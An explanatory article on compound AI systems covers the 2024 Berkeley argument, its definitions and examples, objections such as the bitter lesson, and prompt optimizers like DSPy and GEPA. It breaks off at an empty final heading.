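# Compound AI systems: the 2024 Berkeley argument for systems over models

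## What the 2024 post claimed and what counts as a compound system

A compound AI system does an AI task with several interacting components, rather than with a single model alone. Usually at least one component is a large language model (LLM), a neural network that predicts the next token, or fragment, of text. The others may include a search engine, a program that runs code, or further calls to the same LLM. A chatbot that can report today's news is a compound system, because its model was trained before the news happened and another component has to fetch it.

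A blog post by eleven researchers popularized the term "compound AI systems." It appeared on the Berkeley AI Research blog on February 18, 2024, according to *Curios*, co-author Christopher Potts's list of his own writings. LLMs had caught the public's attention during 2023, and developers were mostly waiting to see what the next model would bring. In *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) argued that this focus was already changing, because more and more of the best results in AI came from systems with several parts rather than from a model alone. They gave a handful of example systems and cited figures from Databricks, a company that sells data and AI software. Of the LLM applications its staff had looked at, 60% used some form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means fetching relevant documents and giving them to the model before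 it answers, and 30% used chains of several steps.

The post also makes a forecast, but its strength varies. Near the start, the post says compound systems "will likely be the best way to maximize AI results in the future". After giving four reasons (cheaper gains, fresh data, control and adjustable cost), it calls them only "a leading paradigm", then returns to "the best way" in the conclusion. The stronger claim is easier to prove wrong, because compound systems would still be a leading paradigm under almost any outcome.

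At least five of the eleven authors had ties to Databricks. Matei Zaharia is its co-founder and chief technology officer, and Naveen Rao led its work on infrastructure for compound systems, according to ACM CAIS's *CAIS 2026 Committees*. Ali Ghodsi is Databricks' chief executive, and Jonathan Frankle worked there too. The programme of the first Compound AI Systems Workshop, which ran in June 2024 alongside Databricks' annual summit, lists Michael Carbin under both MIT and Databricks, and Jared Quincy Davis under Stanford and Foundry, the computing infrastructure company he founded. The post also recommends two Databricks products by name. These ties are a reason to be careful with the 60% figure, though they don't make the argument wrong. The figure presumably describes the sort of customer who buys from Databricks.

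### The definitions, informal and formal

Zaharia and colleagues define a compound AI system as one that "tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components", including repeated model calls, retrievers and external tools. An AI model, by contrast, is "simply a statistical model", such as a Transformer (the standard LLM architecture) that predicts the next token.

A more exact definition comes from *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on tuning compound systems automatically that Zaharia and Omar Khattab co-wrote. It represents a system as Φ = (M, C, X, Y). The symbols are easiest to follow with an example, such as a question-answering system that searches twice. A user asks for the 2011 population of the archipelago that a small parish belongs to. The first search finds a page with the parish's own population and its location, Madeira. The second search has to find Madeira's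 2011 population.

- X and Y are the input and output schemas of the whole system, meaning the fields that go in and come out. Here X is a question and Y is an answer.
- M is the list of modules, the components that call a language model for a defined step. This system has three. M₁ summarizes what the first search found, M₂ writes the second search query, and M₃ writes the answer.
- Each module is itself a bundle, Mᵢ = (πᵢ, θᵢ, Xᵢ, Yᵢ). For M₂, the prompt π₂ might be a single line that asks for a query, given the question and the summary. θ₂ stands for the weights of the model that reads the prompt. X₂ holds the question and summary, and Y₂ holds the query ("Madeira archipelago population in 2011").
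- C is the control logic. It sends the question to the search engine, passes the results to M₁, passes the summary to M₂, runs the second search, calls M₃ and stops.

All three modules can run on the same weights, with only their prompts and schemas differing. The search engine is a tool that C calls, not part of M. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) instead represents the system as a graph, in which a retrieval step is also a node and conditions on the edges determine which node runs next. The difference is largely one of notation, but it affects what an engineer can tune. In the GEPA version, the prompts and weights can be adjusted, while everything inside C is fixed.

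The two definitions differ only in how many components they require. Zaharia and colleagues require more than one. Agrawal and colleagues require only "one or more" model invocations, with or without tools, so a single prompted call qualifies. Lee and colleagues are closer to Zaharia and colleagues on this point, and their survey excludes methods for tuning a single LLM's prompt.

### The six examples

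The scores that follow date from 2023 and early 2024 and are now of historical interest only.

Google's AlphaCode 2 wrote up to a million candidate programs for a competitive programming problem, ran them, filtered out the failures, and clustered the rest. A second fine-tuned model then picked the most promising. *Gemini* (2023) estimates that AlphaCode 2 performed at the 85th percentile of human entrants, and reports that it solved 43% of 77 problems, compared with 25% for the first AlphaCode. The improvement is impressive, but it is poor evidence that systems beat models, because the first AlphaCode also sampled and filtered programs. Both were compound systems, and the later one used a newer model.

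AlphaGeometry is a clearer example. An LLM suggested extra constructions for a geometry problem, such as a new point or line, and a symbolic engine deduced what followed from them. Together they scored between silver and gold medallists on a timed test of olympiad problems.

Medprompt was Microsoft's method for answering medical exam questions with GPT-4. For each question, it looked up similar solved questions, added them to the prompt with reasoning GPT-4 had written, generated up to 11 answers and combined them. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) reported that Medprompt made 27% fewer errors on the MedQA exam questions than the best specialist medical models and was the first to score above 90%. Because the specialist models had used simpler prompts, the fairer comparison is with GPT-4 itself. Zaharia and colleagues put that gain at 9%.

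Another example is Google's test of Gemini Ultra on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Google's software put each question to the model 32 times and had it reason in writing before each answer. If enough of the answers agreed, the software returned the most common one. Otherwise, it discarded all 32 and used the answer the model gave without written reasoning. The team had chosen the threshold for agreement beforehand, using separate validation questions. Gemini Ultra scored 90.04% with this procedure, called CoT@32 (CoT stands for "chain of thought"). With the usual method, a prompt with five example questions and a single reply, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

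Google's launch post compared Gemini Ultra's 90.04% with GPT-4's 86.4%. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Are People Bashing Google Gemini if It's Better Than GPT-4?* called the comparison flawed because Gemini had 32 tries and GPT-4 had one. The Decoder pointed out that Gemini Ultra was behind under the standard prompt. Google's technical report did include a matched test, in which GPT-4 scored 87.29% with the same 32-sample procedure. GPT-4 therefore led by 2.7 points under the standard prompt, while Gemini led by about the same margin under the 32-sample procedure. According to the report's appendix, voting over 32 reasoned answers raised Gemini's score only from 84.0% to 85.0%, and the fallback rule added the other five points. The whole procedure added about three points to GPT-4's score.

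A week later, Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* replied that GPT-4 scored 90.10% with an extended Medprompt, 0.06 points better than Gemini. Interconnects' *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing* objected that Microsoft had no access to Gemini Ultra and could not know what it would score with the same technique. That objection is correct about the ranking, but it doesn't affect the more useful observation that the lead changed depending on the software around the two models, while the models stayed the same.

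The remaining two examples, a product and a technique, are listed without scores. ChatGPT Plus combined an LLM with a web browser, a Python interpreter and an image generator. RAG systems join an LLM to a retriever, and the LLM sometimes writes the search query.

### Code in control, or a model

In five of these six, ordinary code decides what runs next. The Gemini system, for example, runs the model 32 times and then takes a vote, because a programmer fixed those steps in advance. ChatGPT Plus is the exception, because the LLM's output determines when to call a tool and which one. Its control logic is still code, but only a short loop that calls the model, runs whatever tool the output names, adds the result to the text the model reads, and repeats until the model gives a final answer.

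According to Willison's *Building effective agents*, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic later named the two arrangements "workflows" and "agents". In a workflow, models follow paths that a developer has set in advance, while an agent directs its own process and use of tools. A developer can read a workflow's code and limit the number of model calls. An agent may take three steps on one input and forty on the next, which Zaharia and colleagues had already listed as a difficulty in monitoring and debugging agents.

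*Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) includes "explicit control logic" in its definition, which suits workflows better than agents. Agrawal and colleagues allow any control flow and explicitly include agents.

### Where the line blurs

A reasoning model that works through one long chain of thought and then answers counts as a model, not a compound system, because it involves one call and one component. Within that chain, it can try an approach, detect an error and start again. Outside software used to organize this work, but the model's weights now handle it. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early example. Microsoft's *From Medprompt to o1* found that o1-preview, without any special prompting, largely outperformed GPT-4 with Medprompt.

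A model whose training includes tool calls is harder to classify. *Agent models* (2025) describes one that learns, end to end, when to stop thinking and act, and that marks the switch with a special token. The decision is made entirely within the weights, but the network can only output text requesting a search, and another program has to carry it out. The model is therefore a single model when stored, but one part of a compound system when it runs. Zaharia and colleagues partly anticipated this, since they mention Toolformer and LaMDA, two earlier projects that used tool calls during training.

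A product that sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one is a compound system. Only one model answers each question, but the router is also a component. A mixture-of-experts model also routes its input, passing each token to a few of its sub-networks, but it counts as a single model because the routing happens inside the network.

Repeated calls to one model also count as a compound system, because the definition includes multiple calls. Gemini's 32 samples are an example, since C invokes the same module for each one. Taken literally, the definition would also cover ordinary text generation. If the model is the part that predicts the next token, a single paragraph takes a hundred or more calls to it, along with a rule for picking each token and a loop that feeds the choice back in. People don't usually call that a compound system, because by convention one request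 and its finished reply count as a single call. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) treats the agentic end of the field as a spectrum, which seems more accurate than a sharp line.

A definition this wide makes the weak form of the thesis almost irrefutable. If one tool or one extra call turns a model into a system, the best results will come from systems almost automatically, and we learn little when the forecast comes true. A falsifiable version would be that, for a fixed task and budget, the best system built so far outperforms one unaided call to the best available model. On medical exams, o1-preview came close to refuting this version. It fell short because it cost more than GPT-4o, which remained the affordable option, and because combining several of o1-preview's answers was still viable, though expensive. However, adding worked examples to the prompt, a central part of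 Medprompt, made o1-preview perform worse.

### Uptake, and the rival words

Researchers took up the term quickly. The June 2024 workshop drew speakers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and in 2025 Lee and colleagues reviewed 26 methods for optimizing compound systems. They adopted the Berkeley definition but noted that people use the term interchangeably with "multi-agent system", "language model pipeline" and "language model program". In May 2026 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) held a first full conference, the Conference on AI and Agentic Systems (CAIS), in San Jose, with Zaharia and his co-author Heather Miller as general chairs. The *CAIS 2026 Program* lists 63 papers and 46 demonstrations. The conference invites research on "compound ai architectures", but its name uses "agentic" instead of "compound", which suggests that "agentic" was becoming the preferred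 term.

Companies use the term more loosely. Stryker's explainer for IBM, *What are compound AI systems?*, extends it to combinations of "multiple AI models, techniques or systems", which would include much software that predates LLMs. Databricks's glossary entry cites the Berkeley post. Davis promoted compound systems as "networks of networks" in TWIML AI's *Infrastructure Scaling and Compound AI Systems with Jared Quincy Davis* (2025).

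Engineers in 2026 are more likely to talk about agents, scaffolds and harnesses. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) gives the popular formula, agent = model + harness, and notes that the vocabulary has not settled. Its glossary separates the scaffold (the prompts, tool descriptions and memory that the model works from) from the harness (the loop that calls the model and runs its tools). In the notation above, the scaffold is roughly the prompts and schemas, the harness is C, and the model is θ. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* follows the simpler and more common usage, in which scaffold and harness both mean the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, prompts and a loop to act in.

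An agent is a compound system in which the model has most of the control. Not every compound system is an agent; Gemini's voting procedure, for example, is not. The term is also used inconsistently. The Gemini Team called AlphaCode 2 an agent, although its search followed a fixed procedure from start to finish.

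## The reasons for building systems, and the objections

Zaharia and colleagues accepted that models were still improving and saw no clear end to scaling, so their argument for systems doesn't depend on models having stalled. They gave four reasons for building systems, and later evidence has supported some much more strongly than others.

### Better returns from design than from training

Zaharia and colleagues illustrate the first reason with invented numbers. In their example, the best LLM solves 30% of coding contest problems, and tripling its training budget might raise that to 35%, still too low to win a contest. A system that samples many programs from the same model and tests each one might reach 80%. Changing a system's design is also often much faster than waiting for a training run.

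A simple idealized calculation gives a figure like 80%. If the model solves every problem with probability 0.3, five independent tries all fail with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so at least one succeeds about 83% of the time. A perfect verifier, a component that accepts every correct program and no wrong ones, then picks out a correct program.

But a model that always solves three problems in ten and never solves the other seven also averages 30%, and it will stay at 30% however many tries it gets. Real models are presumably somewhere in between. A model that solves half the problems with probability 0.6 and can't solve the rest has the same 30% average, and five tries raise it to 49%. The average alone therefore isn't enough to predict how much repeated sampling will help.

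The result also depends on the verifier's accuracy. If the verifier wrongly accepts one bad program in ten and the system submits the first program accepted, five tries with the first model succeed 73% of the time instead of 83%. More tries can't raise this above 81%, because about a fifth of the accepted programs are wrong.

The comparison also leaves out who pays, and when. A developer pays for training once, and the better model may help with many other tasks, while repeated sampling raises the cost of every problem. The testing component is also useful only for code. Zaharia and colleagues answer that nobody has to choose, since developers of valuable applications will use both. That is sensible, but it makes the first reason advice about getting more from whichever model is available, rather than evidence that design is more effective than training.

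### Fresh and restricted data

A model has no access to today's news or prices unless another component fetches them. A system can also control access to restricted data. A model learns from its whole training set and doesn't separate that data by user, but a retriever can limit its search to the files a user has permission to open, so the model never receives the rest.

The usual objection is that retrieval brings in irrelevant material. *SWE Context Bench* (2026) tested whether coding agents benefit from material saved from earlier, related tasks. The material helped only when it was compact and correctly selected. When agents retrieved freely, the gains were often small, and irrelevant material could make performance worse. This is a good argument against careless retrieval, but a model still has no other way to learn what happened this morning. The second reason should hold however much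 models improve, although it shows only that a model needs at least one tool.

### Control and trust

Training influences a model's behavior but can't guarantee it. Zaharia and colleagues suggest adding controls outside the model, such as filtering its output, retrieving sources for it to cite, or checking facts automatically.

How much control this provides depends on the filter. Ordinary code can guarantee that no reply contains a sixteen-digit number. A second LLM that judges whether a reply is harmful can also make mistakes, so it will probably reduce the number of harmful replies that get through but can't guarantee that none do.

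Later in the same post, the authors warn that adding a content filter to a chatbot can create security risks that the model alone would not have. Suppose a filter blocks any reply that repeats a passage from a confidential file. An outsider can ask the chatbot to repeat guessed passages, and each refusal confirms a correct guess, which reveals part of the file. Developers therefore have to test the security of the whole system, since testing the model and the filter separately would miss this risk.

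### Varied budgets, and what more calls buy

The fourth reason is that each model has a fixed quality and cost, while applications have very different budgets. The best models were too expensive for GitHub Copilot's inline code suggestions, so it used smaller, tuned models with search heuristics. At the other extreme, many users would pay a few dollars for a correct legal opinion, but a GPT-4 answer cost only a few cents. Somebody has to design a system that can put the extra money to use. (FrugalGPT, a method for routing queries among models, addresses the cheap end.)

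Reasoning models have weakened this argument, because a single model can now use more or less computation before it answers. A more basic problem is that legal opinions, unlike programs, can't be tested for correctness. The simplest way to use more computation is to ask the same question many times and take the majority answer, but this can make the results worse.

Suppose a model answers a set of yes-or-no legal questions. Each call is independent, and the model is correct with probability 0.7 on each question in the easier half and 0.4 on each question in the harder half.

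| Calls per question | Easier half correct | Harder half correct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 24.7% | 58.4% |
| 21 | 97.4% | 17.4% | 57.4% |
| 101 | almost 100% | about 2% | about 51% |

Voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to win, whether or not it is correct. Going from one call to three raises accuracy by 8.4 points on the easier half of the questions and lowers it by 4.8 on the harder half, so overall accuracy rises. But votes on the easier questions soon become so lopsided that two more calls rarely change the result. Going from 11 calls to 13 adds 1.6 points on the easier half and subtracts 1.8 on the harder half, so overall accuracy starts to fall. With enough calls, it approaches 50%.

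Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, derived a formula for the peak. If a share α of the questions have probability p₁ of a correct answer (above one half) and the rest have probability p₂ (below one half), the best number of calls in a case like this one is

K* = 2 · ln[ α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂)) ] / ln[ p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁)) ].

For the legal questions this comes to 2 · ln 2 / ln(0.24/0.21), or about 10.4, and the nearest odd number is 11.

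Four of the 2024 post's authors, including Zaharia, worked on this paper, so they were testing their own thesis. They ran GPT-3.5 on four sets of multiple-choice questions, covering school physics, truthfulness, expert-written science and fact-checking, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. One system took a plain majority vote. The other first had an LLM filter out answers it judged wrong. On 500 fact-checking questions, the accuracy of both systems rose and then fell as the number of calls increased from 2 to 1,000. On one of those questions, the model gave the correct answer 34% of the time and a particular wrong answer 56% of the time, so adding votes made the wrong answer more likely to win.

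On the physics questions, the accuracy of plain voting rose and then fell with more calls, while that of filtered voting fell and then rose, so "use fewer calls" isn't a safe rule either. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring accuracy at a few call counts, fitting a curve and using it to choose the number. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but the same thing should happen with any model whose most common answer to some of the questions is wrong.

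### When combining outputs adds anything

Voting picks one of several answers. Other systems merge outputs, for instance by giving copies of a model different subtasks and combining the results. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, asked when merging can produce an output that no single prompt to the same model could.

In the paper's mathematical model, an output is a list of numbers that measure its characteristics, such as the share of a reading list devoted to each topic. The designer can reward only features coarser than these characteristics, which represents the difficulty of writing an exact prompt. Each copy of the AI model returns the output with the highest reward that its abilities and budget allow. The paper includes a proof that merging outputs can add something only if at least one of three mechanisms operates.

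The first is feasibility expansion, in which merging outputs produces one the model could not produce at all. Suppose a model can't list references without inventing a few. If two copies invent different ones, keeping only the references that appear on both lists removes the inventions. This mechanism is sufficient by itself, while the other two are sufficient only in stronger forms.

In support expansion, the merged output covers characteristics that the separate outputs lacked. In the third mechanism, binding-set contraction, the separate outputs lie at a limit on what the model can produce, and the merged output lies inside that limit. One example uses one prompt to request papers on language processing but not computer vision, and another to request the reverse. The overlap between the two lists was almost entirely about deep learning. It included none of the older language-processing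 methods, which accounted for 11% of the closest list from a single prompt.

The theory also implies that keeping only what several outputs have in common adds nothing once a model has no capability limits. Adding outputs together can still help, because the designer's prompt may still be imprecise. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan had GPT-4o-mini compile a reading list on complexity theory and macroeconomics, using prompts that could mention only "computer science theory" and "economics". The merged list was 43% complexity theory and 47% macroeconomics, while the closest list from a single prompt had no macroeconomics. But when one prompt could name both topics, a single call produced roughly half of each, which made the system unnecessary.

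The theory assumes that a model always gives the same output to the same prompt, so it leaves out the gains from sampling a model five times on the same coding problem. It also covers only which outputs are reachable, not how often they are correct.

### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use more computation eventually outperform methods that build in AI researchers' knowledge of a domain. This argument applies to compound systems if a scaffold encodes what its developers know about doing the task and better models make that knowledge unnecessary. Much of the work that goes into a scaffold would then lose its value when a better model arrives.

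The first premise is true of some scaffolds and not others. A coding scaffold encodes a view about how programmers should find things if it builds a graph of a program's files and has the model search it. AlphaCode 2 draws up to a million samples and runs them, which requires very few assumptions about how to program. Sutton named search and learning as general methods that keep improving with computation, so AlphaCode 2 is closer to an example of the bitter lesson than to the hand-designed methods he expected to be overtaken.

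Decent evidence supports the second premise. One example is o1-preview's success on medical exams without Medprompt. For coding, *ContextBench* (2026) compared four elaborate scaffolds with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal one with about 100 lines of agent code that lets the model search and inspect files through basic shell commands. All five used GPT-5 on the same 500 software problems. Mini-SWE-agent solved 47.2% of them, and the elaborate scaffolds solved between 45.2% and 51.2%. When the researchers ran mini-SWE-agent with different models, the results ranged from 36.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 53.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

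The benchmark was designed mainly to measure whether agents find the right code. Human experts had marked the code needed for each fix, and mini-SWE-agent was the best of the five agents at finding the right files without collecting too many wrong ones. The paper calls this "The Bitter Lesson" of coding agents. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) points to a similar conclusion. Across 288 runs with two leading coding agents, files of standing instructions about a project had no measurable effect on correctness, because the agents failed through poor implementation, not because they lacked knowledge of the project. But the study had only 17 tasks, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

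*ContextBench* supports the objection less than its slogan suggests. Three of the four elaborate scaffolds solved more problems than the simple one, and the best solved 20 more out of 500. The comparison also used only one model. To show that better models make scaffolds unnecessary, someone would have to repeat the comparison with weaker and stronger models and find that the gap shrinks as models improve. The simple scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, is also a compound system, since it runs a model in a loop with a shell. The result therefore favors simple systems over complicated ones, but not a model alone.

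Khattab (2025) gave a different reply in *Engineering AI Systems That Endure the Bitter Lesson*. He pointed out that the world already has eight billion general intelligences, and people still write software because they want something reliable that they can control and reason about. Building reliable systems, he said, means "subtracting agency and subtracting intelligence in exactly the right places". However capable the model is, somebody still has to specify what the system should do and what information each user must not see.

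Khattab thinks the real error is hard-coding at too low a level. His example is an old routine that computes a square root by manipulating bits in a way that suits one machine. On a newer machine it may be wrong, and it will probably be slower than the built-in function. The programmer should have just asked for a square root. Long prompts have the same defect, because they mix the definition of the task with formatting rules and tricks that happened to work on one model. He would keep the task definition, the tests of success and the essential control flow, and make everything else replaceable. A developer should use a lower level only after showing that the higher one isn't good enough.

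Khattab's reply is convincing about reliability, but he accepts that scaling search and learning works best for intelligence. The 2024 post, which he co-wrote, predicted that compound systems would "maximize AI results", and results on a hard exam or a difficult proof depend mostly on intelligence. His reply therefore defends the third reason, control, much better than the first. He also leads DSPy, a framework built on the separation he recommends, so he has an interest in the conclusion.

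The objection still holds for components that tell a model how to do something it could learn to do itself, such as a prescribed order for searching a codebase or worked examples of medical reasoning. Developers should expect to throw these away. The objection doesn't apply to components that run code, fetch new information, enforce permissions or cap spending, because better weights do none of those things. Repeated sampling falls between the two, because it is a general method but reasoning models already do some of the same exploring within a single call.

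### Agent teams and single models in 2026 mathematics

Some of the most impressive recent examples of compound systems come from mathematics. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written in Lean, a language in which software checks every logical step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the run began on August 7 and took about eleven days. Dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines, proved 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses, and generated about six billion tokens. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, gave occasional high-level instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon.

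Anthropic reports that several earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after a switch to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies so that agents can decide what to prove next and work in parallel. Prove2Me also stores statements and proofs in separate files to speed up checking, and describes each theorem in plain language so that agents can find and reuse it.

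DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab where Peng and others built Prove2Me, credits the platform with making the proof possible. This was not a controlled experiment. Peng worked on both sides of the comparison, and about 7% of the final proof's substantive lines came from the failed attempts. Still, the remedy fit the failure well. It was a way of organizing work and contained no number theory, which makes it the sort of scaffold that the bitter lesson threatens least.

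In October, Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines. People contributed more here than in the Fermat project. The project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, names 31 contributors and includes the blueprint they gave the agents at the start. The team found a problem in one published argument and worked around it.

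Both projects easily beat one unaided call to the best model, since no single reply could run to millions of lines. Conditions were also close to ideal for a compound system, because the mathematics was already known, the work divided into thousands of pieces, and Lean is about as close to a perfect verifier as exists. But Lean can only confirm that a proof establishes the statement it was given, so Anthropic had to check separately that its statement of Fermat's theorem matched the one in Lean's main community library.

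Discovering new mathematics may be harder to divide into separate tasks, and the credit for it often goes to a named model. Anthropic contrasts the Fermat project with recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics, and calls a number of its own recent results "Claude-authored". That credit alone doesn't favor models over systems, because it doesn't show how many calls or tools a result took. Anthropic says Claude wrote many of these proofs in Lean as it worked, and appeared to use the partial versions to check its hypotheses. A model that uses a proof checker as it works is a compound system under the 2024 definition, even when only the model gets the credit. Measuring how much the checker contributed would require giving the same model the same problem without it.

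## How a whole system is optimized: DSPy and its successors

Engineers train a neural network by gradient descent. Software calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the error, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. This only works if every step between the weights and the error is differentiable, which roughly means that a small change in the input produces a small, predictable change in the output. Search engines and code interpreters aren't differentiable. Changing one word of a query may return the same pages or completely different ones, and neither result shows which small change would reduce the error. Developers therefore can't train a system with a search engine in the middle as if it were one network. Many developers also rent their models and have no access to the weights.

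The alternative is to try changes and keep the ones that score better. Agrawal and colleagues state the problem in the notation introduced earlier, with Π for the prompts of all the modules and Θ for their weights:

(Π\*, Θ\*) = argmax E[ μ(Φ(x; Π, Θ), m) ], using at most B rollouts.

Here x is a task, m is the information needed to grade it (such as the correct answer or a set of unit tests), and μ is a score from 0 to 1. A rollout is one complete run of the system on one task, with its score. The aim is to find the prompts and weights with the highest expected score on tasks of this kind, using no more than B rollouts. The limit matters because each rollout may involve several paid model calls. An optimizer can measure scores only on the tasks it has, so a high score may not carry over to new ones.

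### DSPy: signatures, modules and optimizers

*DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) presented a Python framework that separates what a module should do from the prompt that gets a particular model to do it. The developer writes a signature, such as `context, question -> answer`, which names the inputs and outputs. A module combines the signature with a prompting technique. Predict asks for the answer directly, while ChainOfThought has the model write out its reasoning first. An optimizer takes the program, some training examples and a metric, and returns a version with better prompts, examples or weights.

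A small RAG program needs only a retriever, which fetches three passages for the user's question, and a ChainOfThought module with the signature above, which turns the passages and question into an answer. The developer writes no instructions or worked examples. Replacing "answer" with "search_query" in the signature would make the program write search queries instead.

The simplest way to improve such a program is bootstrapping. DSPy runs the program on each training question and records every module's inputs and outputs. If the final answer passes the metric, DSPy keeps the recorded steps as examples and inserts them into the prompts of the modules that produced them. The developer has to supply only questions and final answers, because the successful runs provide the intermediate passages and reasoning.

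Bootstrapping is more useful in a system with several modules. In the Madeira example, nobody has to label a good second search query. If a run ends with the correct population, the query it used becomes an example for the module that writes queries. But a run can reach the right answer by luck, and bootstrapping will then keep its bad reasoning. To reduce this risk, DSPy can assemble several sets of examples at random and keep the set that scores best on validation questions. It can also use the recorded steps to fine-tune a small model.

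### What the 2023 gains consisted of

Khattab and colleagues reported that DSPy raised GPT-3.5 from 33% to 82% on grade-school math problems and from 32% to 46% on questions that need more than one search. Each baseline was a single Predict module whose prompt contained randomly chosen questions and answers, without reasoning or retrieval. The final systems used different programs as well as better prompts, and combined the answers of several optimized copies.

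On the math problems, switching to a program that reasons before answering raised development-set accuracy from 33% to 63%, bootstrapping raised it to 80%, and combining copies raised it to 88% (82% on the test set). More than half of the gain therefore came from a better program. Bootstrapping still replaced human effort. On the test set, the reasoning program scored 72.9% with bootstrapped examples and 72.4% with reasoning written by people.

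The search questions show the opposite pattern. With random examples, a program that searched twice scored 31.2% on the test set, no better than the baseline's 31.5%. Bootstrapping raised the program's score to 39.6%, and combining copies of it raised the score to 45.6% on half of the test questions. The better design helped only after its modules had learned to write queries. These scores are long out of date, but they are a good reason to ask how much of any optimizer's gain came from the program and how much from the tuning.

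### GEPA: rewriting prompts from feedback

Bootstrapping discards failed runs, although a failed run often shows what went wrong. GEPA, the optimizer Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025, has a language model read the runs and rewrite the prompts. It leaves the weights alone. One round works as follows:

1. GEPA selects a candidate, meaning one version of the system with a particular set of prompts. At the start there is only the original.
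2. It picks one module, taking the modules in turn, and runs the candidate on a minibatch of three training tasks.
3. A feedback function returns a score and an explanation for each run, such as a compiler error or a list of documents the search missed.
4. A language model reads the module's prompt, the runs and the feedback, and writes a new prompt.
5. GEPA runs the new version on the same three tasks. If the score improves, the new version joins the pool and GEPA tests it on every validation task. Otherwise GEPA discards it.

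When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score. The module that writes the second query in the Madeira example started with a one-line prompt, which GEPA expanded into a page of instructions to look for the missing information and not rephrase the original question.

Validation uses most of the budget. On HotpotQA, the multi-search benchmark, GEPA had 300 validation tasks and a budget of 6,871 rollouts. Each rewrite takes six rollouts to try and, if GEPA accepts it, another 300 to validate, so the budget covers at most about 21 accepted rewrites.

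The rule for selecting candidates is less obvious. Always rewriting the best candidate can trap the search, because a prompt with a good average may be hard to improve further. GEPA instead looks for the best candidates on each validation task. Suppose there are three candidates and four tasks:

| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average | Tasks led | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
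| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 2 | 40% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 2 | 40% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% | 1 | 20% |

C has the lowest average but survives because nothing else solves task 4. The odds are 2:2:1, in proportion to the number of tasks where each candidate has or ties for the top score. A fourth candidate that solved only task 2 would drop out, because A solves that task and others. C won't be the final answer as it stands, but its prompt may contain a lesson that a descendant can combine with others.

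Agrawal and colleagues tested the rule on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The rule improved scores by 12.4 points over the unoptimized system, compared with 6.1 points for always choosing the best candidate.

### The comparison with reinforcement learning

The main rival was GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that makes several attempts at each task and adjusts the weights to favor attempts that score above the group's average. Both methods started from the same Qwen3 8B systems. Test scores, in percent, were:

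| Benchmark | Unoptimized | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-search questions) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (answering without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (precise output rules) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
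| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA scored about 6 points higher than GRPO on average and beat it on every benchmark except AIME. It won by the most on HotpotQA and HoVer, where its feedback listed the documents the system still had to find, while GRPO learned only from a numerical score. GEPA's ability to use such information is a real advantage, but a developer whose metric returns only a number would probably gain less.

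The paper also claims "up to 35x fewer rollouts". This comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO's full run took 24,000. GEPA's full runs averaged 3,936 rollouts, about a sixth of GRPO's. GEPA's rollout counts exclude the model calls that write new prompts.

The test used one small model, and GRPO mostly trained a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA) rather than the whole network. A check with full training gave a similar result, but only on a simplified version of HoVer. The comparison is good evidence for rewriting prompts first when rollouts are scarce. It is weak evidence about reinforcement learning at the scale AI companies use, and the AIME result suggests that weight training may work better when the model needs stronger reasoning rather than a better understanding of the task.

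GEPA also works on models whose weights are private. It raised GPT-4.1 mini's scores by 12.2 points on average, compared with 5.6 for MIPROv2, an earlier DSPy optimizer that searches over combinations of instructions and examples. The six GEPA runs cost $86 in total.

### What outside tests found

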